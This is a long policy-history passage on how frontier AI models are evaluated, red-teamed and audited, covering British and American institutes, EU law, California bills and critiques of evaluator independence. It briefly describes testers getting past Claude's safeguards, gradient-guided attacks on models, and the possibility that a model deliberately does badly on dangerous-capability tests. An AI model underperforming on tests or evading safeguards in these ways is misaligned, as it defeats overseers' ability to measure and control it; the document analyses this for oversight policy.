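The institute was strong on independence, one of the four features of an audit. It had no commercial stake in the result, and the government had given its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million. It could also draw on secret knowledge about weapons that no private auditor would have. But it lacked criteria for judging the models, and its conclusions had no legal effect.

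### How the institute tested a model

The institute's researchers did much of the work before they saw the model. They wrote, reviewed and approved their experiments, a draft of the report and the kinds of headline statements it would contain. They compared this to preregistration, in which scientists publish their plan before they collect data. Preparing this way saves time when a release is days away, and it makes it harder for testers to choose which results to count once they have seen them.

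The company then had to provide access. The institute wanted the version the company would release and also a "helpful only" version, which answers requests without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It wanted to switch the safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks, which ARC had been unable to do with GPT-4. It also asked for technical discussions with the developer's own testers, and for guarantees that the company would not log the questions, since a log would give the company a copy of the test.

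The institute sorted its tests into tiers. The first consisted of automated tests, such as sets of questions that another AI model graded against experts' instructions, and took one to two weeks including the report. If the results were worrying or surprising, researchers spent another week or two on the second tier, devising new attacks and looking closely at individual successes and failures. For a large jump in ability, they would go on to a third tier, in which experts red-teamed the model at length. This tier could take several weeks and could include "uplift" studies, which compare people working with the model and people working without it, as OpenAI had done with biologists.

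Testing a model that set off every alarm would therefore take well over a month, longer than a company in a hurry was likely to allow. The institute was considering doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the planned release, but admitted that nobody knew how to define "similar".

The other weakness is in the first step, the automated tests, which the institute itself rated low in accuracy but used to decide whether to look harder. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, the inquiry could end there, and the staff listed such false negatives among their open questions. They reduced the risk by trying to get the best possible performance out of each model, using better prompts, extra training and software tools. To keep this from inflating scores, they used separate tasks for tuning and testing, as the speech-recognition contests had.

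To interpret the scores, the institute also compared each model with other models and with people, either experts or novices depending on the danger. A novice baseline matters for biological weapons if the fear is that amateurs will try to make them. Matching the human group to the danger gives a sounder comparison than a single human average, but it does not set a pass mark.

The staff's "gold standard" for release decisions included a full set of risk and capability thresholds. They hoped eventually to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, and so give auditors criteria to apply. In 2024 they had only begun to identify the thresholds, and they thought governments should have a significant role in setting them.

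Late in 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart, which belonged to NIST, jointly published tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reports that in most cases the American testers got past the safeguards they tested on the Claude model, and it gave answers it should have withheld. The testers said this matched earlier research on other systems. The finding might have counted as a failure if there had been a standard, but there was none, and Anthropic kept the model on sale.

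### New names in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as promising that the institute's work "won't change", but also announces that it will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's founding document had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects for evaluation, so at least the mandate had changed. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse.

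In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle defended the change on the ground that the staff were scientists and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". This argument is weak because Britain's Equality Act already prohibits discrimination, so the institute could have measured gaps between groups and left the verdict to the courts. It does the same with hacking, measuring a model's skill without deciding how much is too much. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports the objections of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Few people remarked that, in dropping bias, the government's institute had given up the subject on which fairness auditors and government evaluators could most easily have shared methods.

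On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The centre stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. It would still run "evaluations", focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick added the assessment of foreign systems, including a search for hidden back doors. He also gave the centre an odd task for an evaluator, which was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

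Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the old institute had never had the power to impose any. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, argued that the new name put innovation, speed and competition with other countries above long-term risk and public accountability. The new list of tasks supports this argument, though the testing itself changed less than the rhetoric and remained voluntary. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause in Trump's June 2026 order under which the scheme cannot be read as mandatory licensing.

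The international network followed in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission had founded it in San Francisco in November 2024. Their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), called them "technical organisations" and set out plans for joint tests and shared ways of interpreting the results. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members under the new name, with Britain as coordinator. They have since met in Seoul to continue work on best practice for evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

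"Safety" disappeared from all three names within a year, but "evaluation" remained in all three programmes. An evaluator can keep the same tests when a new minister cares about different dangers, whereas an auditor whose criteria came from a law would have had to wait for parliament to change that law.

### Two European laws

Google, Meta and Microsoft each run at least one very large online platform or search engine and also build general-purpose AI models. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires them to hire independent auditors for their platforms and search engines, while its AI Act of 2024 lets them test their own models.

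Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any in the following 12. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must also have proven expertise in risk management and show objectivity, in particular by following a professional code or suitable standards. The company itself has to verify these qualifications, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. An auditor that meets these requirements gets access to the company's data and premises.

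The audit ends in an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's rules of October 2023, which EURLexa reproduces, a positive conclusion means that the auditor has found compliance "with a reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels accountants use. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. The company may refuse a recommendation, but must explain why and what it will do instead.

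The weak point of DSA audits is their criteria. The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to minors, but doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. The platforms therefore propose benchmarks (in the accounting sense) for their own compliance, and the auditor may comment on them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), a critique of the first 19 reports, welcomes the disclosure of these benchmarks but asks for improvements in later rounds.

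Even so, auditors have been willing to give their clients negative findings. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in 2024 every audit report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In 2025 auditors gave negative opinions on 19 platforms. Only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. KPMG (2026) puts the share of negative opinions much lower, at 6% in the second year, down from 11%. KPMG evidently counts conclusions on single duties, and one negative conclusion is enough to make the opinion on a whole platform negative. If an audit covered a hypothetical 50 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of failing, only about one platform in 22 would pass them all.

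*Article 55* of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Providers must "perform model evaluation" using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the testing may be done internally or by independent external testers, "as appropriate".

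The article sets no conditions on the examiner, who may be the provider itself, and requires no opinion. Until the EU has official technical standards, providers can show that they comply by following a 2025 code of practice, which includes external evaluations. A provider that follows neither the code nor the standards must show the Commission that its alternative is adequate. The AI Act does use "audit" elsewhere. For some high-risk systems, outside bodies must periodically audit the provider's quality management, and these audits resemble the work that ISO's guidelines describe.

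Suppose the same company, a video platform, is in trouble under both laws. Its auditor concludes that it did not properly assess the risks to minors. The Commission and the national regulator receive the report, and the company has to publish it. The auditor's opinion is not a finding that the company broke the law, so the Commission would still have to investigate and decide for itself, but it would start with a signed conclusion from someone with access to the company's records. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, a ceiling that Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit* cites in advertising these audits. The DSA also gives users the right to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach. A parent who sued could put the auditor's opinion before a court, which would be free to disagree with it.

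The same company's engineers find that its new model is good at breaking into computer networks. The score itself is not a breach, but the company has to document the test and reduce the risk, and the legal question is whether it did so adequately. The Commission can demand the documentation. If the documentation is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €6 billion under the DSA and €3 billion under the AI Act.

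The Commission therefore has considerable powers over models, and experts it appointed would be more independent than an auditor the company chose and paid. But Article 55 requires no routine outside examination. Nobody outside the company has to examine the model unless the Commission decides to act, and the Commission must first suspect a problem from the company's own account or some other warning. Private claimants are in a weaker position still, because the AI Act contains no right to compensation like the DSA's and its tests produce no outside opinion to show a judge.

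### California writes an audit clause and deletes it

No American law required outside testing of leading models when Pillay surveyed the field in December 2024, though California had almost adopted such a requirement three months earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the director of Apollo Research, told Pillay that requiring it was "basically a no-brainer" and that finance had long had mandatory third-party audits.

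Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that it did not cause or enable "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 they would also have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check their compliance.

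On paper the clause had all four features. It required an independent auditor who would see unredacted documents and follow best practices for auditors, and later binding rules from a state agency. The criteria were the duties in the bill, including the developer's duty to follow its own protocol. The lead auditor had to sign the report, the developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full text and sue over violations. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important would have faced a fine.

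The auditor did not have to certify that a model was safe, which removed much of the difficulty that had kept the British institute from certifying anything. Checking that a company had written a protocol and followed it is ordinary audit work. Judging "reasonable care" is harder, because courts usually decide that after an accident, by comparing what the defendant did with what others in the industry would have done. In 2024 the industry was only a few companies, whose policies were new and differed from one another.

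Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise the bill's audits in his message. A legislature could have answered his objection to the choice of models by changing the bill's scope.

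Newsom then asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice on frontier AI. In their final report, in June 2025, they favoured transparency and third-party risk assessments. In July Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. That version also required annual independent audits, but only from 2030, which would have given a profession of AI auditors more than four years to form.

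Legislators removed the audit clause in early September, most likely for two reasons. Technology companies had opposed mandatory third-party audits as too burdensome, and Wiener needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his previous attempt. Neither reason proves that Newsom would have rejected the bill over the audit clause. He signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

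As signed, SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A false or misleading statement about the company's compliance can itself be a violation, so the state has a criterion to enforce, though the company writes most of it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far "third-party evaluators" were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so.

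## Critics of testing without audit, and the replies, 2022 to 2025

In 2022, three years before California passed SB 53, researchers who study audits warned that testing on the company's own terms gives the public little protection. They had seen the same faults in work that companies sold as audits, so they were objecting to more than the choice of word. Evaluators have answered some of the criticism well and conceded much of the rest.

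### Who picks and pays the examiner

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared 13 mostly American schemes for checking companies and institutions, from nursing-home inspections to organic food labels. They noted who chooses and pays each scheme's examiner, what the examiner may see, whether the examiner needs accreditation, and what follows from the findings. All 13 give the examiner access to information that outsiders would not normally get. In many, including the audit of company accounts, the company picks and pays its own examiner, but if that examiner comes from outside the company, the scheme requires accreditation.

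There is good evidence that payment affects what examiners report. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. None of this evidence comes from AI, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so an evaluator who loses one client loses a large part of the market.

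HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA reviewed the documentation of one HireVue assessment but did not independently test the company's data or models, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, paid for a "cooperative audit" and helped frame the questions, and several Pymetrics employees co-authored the resulting paper. When Pymetrics marketed this as a third-party audit, many researchers in the field objected in an open letter.

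Raji and colleagues concluded that an outside audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few obligations afterwards. ARC's test of GPT-4 fits much of that description.

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. Of the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% said that clients would not commit to fixing the problems the auditors found. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods. Only seven supplied any documentation, and four linked to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more. The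 respondents were mostly American and may not be typical, but they had little reason to exaggerate how often clients ignored them.

The same survey contains the best defence of evaluators who work by invitation. None of the in-house auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of hired contractors and half of the auditors who had no contract with the company. These percentages come from a few dozen people at most, but the pattern is unsurprising, because outsiders need the developer's invitation to test an unreleased model, which was not true of the face-analysis services in Gender Shades. If the danger is that a model will help someone build a weapon, a fully independent test that starts on release day may come too late.

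This is a good reason to accept a developer's invitation, but it does not justify every condition the developer attaches. METR's chief executive said in an interview that she wouldn't describe its early work as "actually providing meaningful oversight". The testers had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no formal authorisation to alert anyone if they were worried. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, quotes the remark as an admission. The remark also shows that METR was not overstating its role. What evaluators may publish was still in dispute in 2026.

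In 2023, Apollo Research conceded that auditors who depend on a few large customers have an incentive to become "sycophantic". It compared this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis and proposed that regulators, rather than laboratories, choose the auditors. Raji and colleagues had similarly recommended a central fund or an oversight board to keep companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

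NIST's long-running tests of face recognition offer a partial model. Companies let NIST run their software through a special interface, so they don't have to reveal how it works. But for years NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups, and it started only after Gender Shades, so a public tester's independence from companies does not ensure that it tests for the right things.

### What the examiner can see

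An examiner with no conflict of interest can still only report on what the developer lets them examine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction between black-box and white-box software testing to AI. They argue that rigorous audits need access to a model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output.

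| Access | What the examiner gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | Test questions; attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Attacks guided by gradients; study of the model's inner workings; a search for dormant abilities |
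| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, the developer's own test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

The difference between black-box and white-box testing is clearest in attacks. A tester with black-box access has to guess which wording will get a model to answer a forbidden question. With white-box access, a program can use the model's gradients to calculate which changes to the wording would most raise the probability of a forbidden answer, make one of them and repeat. The result may be a nonsense string that no person would have typed.

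Suppose, with invented numbers, that a black-box tester sends a model 10,000 requests of the kind its users make and gets no harmful answers. The tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in 10,000. If users send 100 million such requests a day, the model could still give almost 30,000 harmful answers a day. The test also covers only requests like those in the sample, and an attacker will look for unusual ones.

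Casper and colleagues add that black-box results can mislead. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the flaw. The examiner also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the examiner may not know whether the model learned to refuse or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief could run it without the filter.

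The conclusions an examiner can draw depend on the access they have. An examiner with black-box access who gets a dangerous answer has shown that the model can give it. If they get none, they can say only that they failed to find one with a certain amount of effort. An examiner who also fails after using gradients and further training has better grounds for confidence, because most real attackers have weaker tools. With outside-the-box access, an examiner can also draw conclusions about the developer, for example by checking whether test questions were in the training data. An auditor who wants to know whether a company kept its promises would need this kind of access most.

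As of January 2024, outside testers of leading models were publicly known to have received black-box access and a few documents. Companies worry that more access would lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that an examiner can run any procedure on the model through an interface that prevents copying of the weights, or work on site in a secure room. They add that other industries use contracts to protect the secrets their auditors see. Outside universities, Britain's institute also asked developers for deeper access.

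*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing as a minimum. It argues that outputs are concrete evidence of how the particular system under audit behaves, whereas documents describe what the developer built or meant to build. The method also suits AI better than most subjects of an audit, because an examiner can put a thousand nearly identical questions to a model, while an employer who received a thousand nearly identical CVs would become suspicious. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

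Deeper access would also have limits. Apollo Research, three of whose staff co-wrote Casper's paper, wrote that tools for understanding a model's inner workings were still very limited. It thought auditors could at best prove that a dangerous ability was present, not that it was absent.

Barnett and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they argue that an evaluator who concludes a model is harmless because it failed a test of a dangerous ability is making at least three assumptions. The first is that the evaluator has thought of every way the model could cause harm. The second is that the test is a fair stand-in for the real danger, so that a model that fails it could not do the dangerous thing by another route. A model might fail to find a flaw in a company's software,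 for example, but still get into its network by tricking an employee into revealing a password. The third is that the test drew out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse, since experts can study what people who would misuse a model know and do. They do not see how anyone could justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, which might find routes no human would think of or deliberately do badly on the test.

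Predicting what future models can do requires seven more assumptions. Developers plan to watch for an ability that warns of a dangerous one, and to stop before the dangerous one appears. This works only if the warning ability appears first, and early enough for them to stop. Nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap between the two, or how long it will be.

Barnett and Thiergart want evaluations to continue, because the results are useful. But they propose that regulators make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if these are inadequate. They do not call this an audit, but the experts would be checking a company's written claims and reaching a conclusion with consequences, which is most of what an auditor does.

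### Findings that nobody has to act on

The most common complaint about evaluations is that they need not have any consequences. Birhane and colleagues found that this was also true of audits. They collected 341 academic studies by reading through the proceedings of several computing conferences from 2018 to 2022 and searching two large libraries of papers for words such as "audit", "bias" and "accountability". They included a study only if it examined an identifiable system, or a close stand-in, and aimed at least implicitly to hold someone to account. They also reviewed audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, consultancies and law firms.

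They looked for changes such as a recall, a redesign, a new company policy or a new law, and called such impact "fairly uncommon". Gender Shades was an exception. Most of these studies came from academics with no legal power over the companies, and calling a study an audit did not make a company act on it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) made the same complaint about evaluations of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its researchers reviewed the literature and, between January and April 2024, interviewed 16 experts from model developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. They concluded that evaluations were voluntary, that companies could choose which to run, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. Most evaluations seemed to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity"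 rather than regulators or the public. Interviewees said the results did not always change what a company did or released.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how often companies ignore results. But the institute also ranked the possible uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time: exploring risks came first, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing models before sale last. It wanted regulators to have the power to block unsafe releases, but did not think evaluation methods alone could yet support such decisions. The British government refused to certify models for a similar reason.

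Critics of red-teaming found that it lacked criteria as well as consequences. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used public reports to examine six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two by Anthropic, and the public event at DEF CON. They also surveyed the research literature and read the comments organisations had sent NIST about Biden's order.

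The six exercises had little in common. Some had a precise target, such as risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". The attackers were experts, crowds or other language models, and each kind missed different things. Crowds working under time limits kept returning to topics where bad answers were easy to get, which left harder topics untested. Only three exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and no standard required more.

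Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming could help a company internally, but said that presenting it as the answer to every safety concern verged on "security theater". They listed questions for anyone planning an exercise, including how much risk is acceptable, who must fix the problems and who will make sure they do. A team that answered the full list would have set criteria and assigned consequences, and would be partway to an audit. Feffer and colleagues noted that Friedler and others had similarly argued for red-teaming with concrete definitions of harm, alongside other kinds of evaluation.

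Practitioners have replied by citing their own experience. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by members of Microsoft's red team, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about AI red teaming and responds with case studies from the team's work on more than 100 of the company's products. The team imitates real attacks on complete products, which a benchmark run on the model alone cannot do. This partly answers Majumdar and colleagues' objection that AI red teams focus too narrowly on flaws in models, but it does not answer Feffer's objection, because Microsoft's team was testing Microsoft's products and the company decided what to publish.

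Probably the strongest argument for keeping red-teaming separate from auditing comes from computer security. Feffer and colleagues cite two specialists, Wood and Duggan, who wrote that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one could reduce how much people share about weaknesses. An engineer who expects a verdict rather than help has a reason to keep quiet about the part of the system that worries them. But this argument holds only as long as the red team's findings are used to improve the product. Once a company cites the exercise to the public as evidence of safety, it is asking for the trust that people give to an audit, and it can no longer use this argument to defend keeping the exercise informal.

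### Whether the softer word served the companies

Some critics suspect that these weaknesses suit the companies. In *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations do harm and that people who fear human extinction should stop funding them. The essay names METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

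The essay's main evidence comes from Apollo Research, one of the organizations it criticizes. In 2023 Apollo published a theory of change, an account of how its work was supposed to make the world safer. It assumed, among other things, that regulations would require independent external audits and action after worrying results. If auditors' recommendations led to nothing, Apollo wrote, there was "not much point in doing audits". The author replies that no such regulation exists and that, as far as the author knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block or delay a model. On this view, evaluations absorbed money and talent that should have gone into getting the laws passed.

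The author also thinks evaluators have reversed the burden of proof. Most leading experts agree that AI poses some risk of human extinction but disagree widely about how large the risk is and how to make advanced AI safe, so the author thinks companies should have to show that their work is safe. Evaluators instead let development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The author also argues that evaluators cannot be independent when companies decide on their access and staff move between the two. The author reports that insiders said they could not criticise developers publicly without losing access. Readers cannot check this because the insiders are anonymous, but it fits what METR's chief executive said openly about non-disclosure agreements.

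In the comments, one person pointed out that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and wrote that evaluators had often helped get such laws passed. Another noted that the code of practice under the AI Act calls for external evaluations. A third described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which legislators are reluctant to require a test that nobody knows how to carry out. If evaluators already exist, a law only has to make their work compulsory.

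Commenters were more critical of the author's evidence on personal ties, such as an American official once sharing a house with Anthropic's chief executive. One noted that this was nine years earlier. Another compared the movement of staff to that between Wall Street and its regulators, where expertise is also scarce. But others thought that evaluators and developers move in the same social circles, and that a competent organisation from outside them would be valuable. The concern has support in accounting, where independence rules cover personal as well as financial ties.

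One commenter replied to the criticism about the burden of proof that in countries such as the United States, an activity is legal until someone persuades legislators to restrict it. American drug makers could once sell almost anything, and the government imposed today's strict duties of proof in 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker rules. This explains why evaluators start with the burden of proof, but it does not show that evaluations will lead to similar duties for AI developers. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would keep the tests and put the burden back on the developer.

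The claim that evaluations crowd out law is hard to test, since nobody can observe what would have happened without evaluators. But California legislators twice drafted audit requirements while evaluation was flourishing, which counts against the claim.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht supports evaluations but names four threats to their future in policy: their entanglement with the wider AI safety movement, incentives that favour less helpful tests, results that are easy to misread, and the normalisation of inaction. The last seems the most serious, because officials may learn to treat alarming results as routine if evaluators keep publishing them and nothing happens. A commenter on LessWrong worried about reassuring results too. An evaluator who tells a minister that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe, even if right, may leave the minister complacent about the next model.

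None of this shows that companies or evaluators chose the word "evaluation" to avoid scrutiny. Evaluators avoiding the word "audit" would hardly have called themselves auditors, as Apollo Research did. Apollo's comments to the US government on Biden's order defined auditing, evaluations, benchmarking and red-teaming separately. Casper's paper, which had three co-authors from Apollo, used "audit" throughout and appeared at FAccT, the main conference of the fairness researchers, who had been publishing audits there for years. It defined an audit as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata, combining the fairness researchers' term with the evaluators' language.

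People on the fairness side also knew that the term "audit" was disputed. Costanza-Chock and colleagues acknowledged that their survey might have missed people who did similar work but rejected the "audit" framing. The two groups used different terms, but they read each other's work, and either could have adopted the other's term.

Companies also used the word "audit" when it suited them. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave "input/output auditing" as an example. Casper and colleagues cite this as lobbying to limit what auditors could see. Google accepted "audit", the stronger term, as long as access was limited, so what a company gains seems to depend on how much the examiner can see and do, whatever the examination is called.

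### Audits before there are standards

The hiring companies had gone further and advertised their audits. Raji and colleagues also cite Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal actions over how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

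Critics, including Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, use the term "audit-washing" for a company's use of a weak check to look accountable, where the word "audit" makes the check seem more credible than it is. People who hear that a model has passed an "audit" may assume that a profession with rules and penalties backs the result, while people who hear that the company "evaluated" it may ask how. In 2022 Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point".

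The auditors in that survey mostly agreed. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, and an internal auditor at a social media company said "there are literally no standards". Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, but they split almost evenly on whether it should define what an audit is. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing company called Parity, feared that without a definition dishonest firms would rush to sell worthless audits. Cathy O'Neil, who had carried out the HireVue audit through ORCAA, feared that legislators would define audits too early and too narrowly. New York's law on hiring tools later gave both of them some support, because it required one narrow calculation and set loose rules for everything else.

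In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended this worry to frontier AI, arguing that current efforts to write audit standards can do harm. Internal audits easily become "safety-washing", standards that companies write for themselves lack credibility, and a fixed standard goes out of date. Within a year of its launch, ChatGPT had a new underlying model and could accept and generate images, so an audit designed for the original would have missed most of what the product could do. Companies may also see the questions in a fixed test beforehand. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI. Even if a company never trains on such questions, it can use them to choose among versions of its model, which makes the final score less meaningful.

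Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a permanent board that would revise its expectations as the technology changes. They separate AI standards, which specify what systems and their makers must do, from audit standards, which specify how auditors must work. The board would maintain audit standards and have auditors examine how a company develops a model as well as the finished product, as inspectors of drug makers and nuclear plants do. It would also push companies towards a safety culture, for example by asking staff how seriously their employer takes safety, as American aviation inspectors do. Manheim and colleagues note that even the boards they admire can fall under the influence of the industries they oversee.

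Standards would not remove the politics from auditing. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that established accounting firms, standards bodies and venture capital will shape the new profession, and asks fairness researchers "whose vision of 'auditing' they have in mind." Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *The Standards Metaphor*, warn that talk of standards for AI can obscure important policy decisions. One such decision is how much risk the public should bear, which a board of experts could not settle by knowing more about models.

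But if nobody may use the word "audit" until good standards exist, it is hard to see where the standards would come from. An engineering standard for face-analysis software drew directly on an earlier audit, Gender Shades. Checks can also improve once they have begun. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

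Accountants called their work auditing long before anyone supervised it closely. The United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies only in 2002, after Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Once the board began inspecting audit firms, some of the worst left the market.

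## Researchers define an audit for frontier AI, 2025 to early 2026

In 2023 Miranda Bogen founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington. In a 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, she recalled that one reason for the lab was that advocates wanted audits of AI but could not say what an audit was. People used "audit", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. She worried that a legislature might require one of these, and companies might comply, without making anyone safer.

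### Two scales instead of a definition

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, ranked examinations by scope and independence rather than by name. An exploratory examination looks for any harm, a structured one works through a list of possible harms, a focused one investigates a single harm in depth, and a specific one checks a single metric or requirement. The least independent examiners are the developer's own team, followed by contractors and separate internal teams, and the most independent are outsiders whom the company cannot constrain.

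New York's law on hiring software requires a very specific examination by a fairly independent auditor. The resulting figures are easy to compare, but they don't cover forms of discrimination that nobody thought to measure. A developer's own red team looks for any failure before release, but it has little independence. ARC's test of GPT-4 falls somewhere between the two, because ARC focused on one danger and was separate from OpenAI but worked on OpenAI's terms.

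Bogen argued that more independent examiners tend to have less access, as the 2022 survey of auditors had also suggested. She therefore wanted several kinds of examination, and wanted evaluators to decide before a test which results would be concerning.

The scales let people compare examinations without first agreeing on a vocabulary. But they do not show whether the examiner is qualified or who may rely on the result, so a licensed auditor's signed opinion and a consultant's private memo could get the same rating on both scales.

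Readers also need to know enough about an examination to rate it on the scales. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, only three gave any details of how the company had selected the examiners, what conflicts of interest they had or what their contract said. Even those details mostly concerned the people hired as a human comparison group. Seven reports specified the access, computing power or time that the examiners had. Twelve described the examiners' expertise, but only three described their background. No report stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

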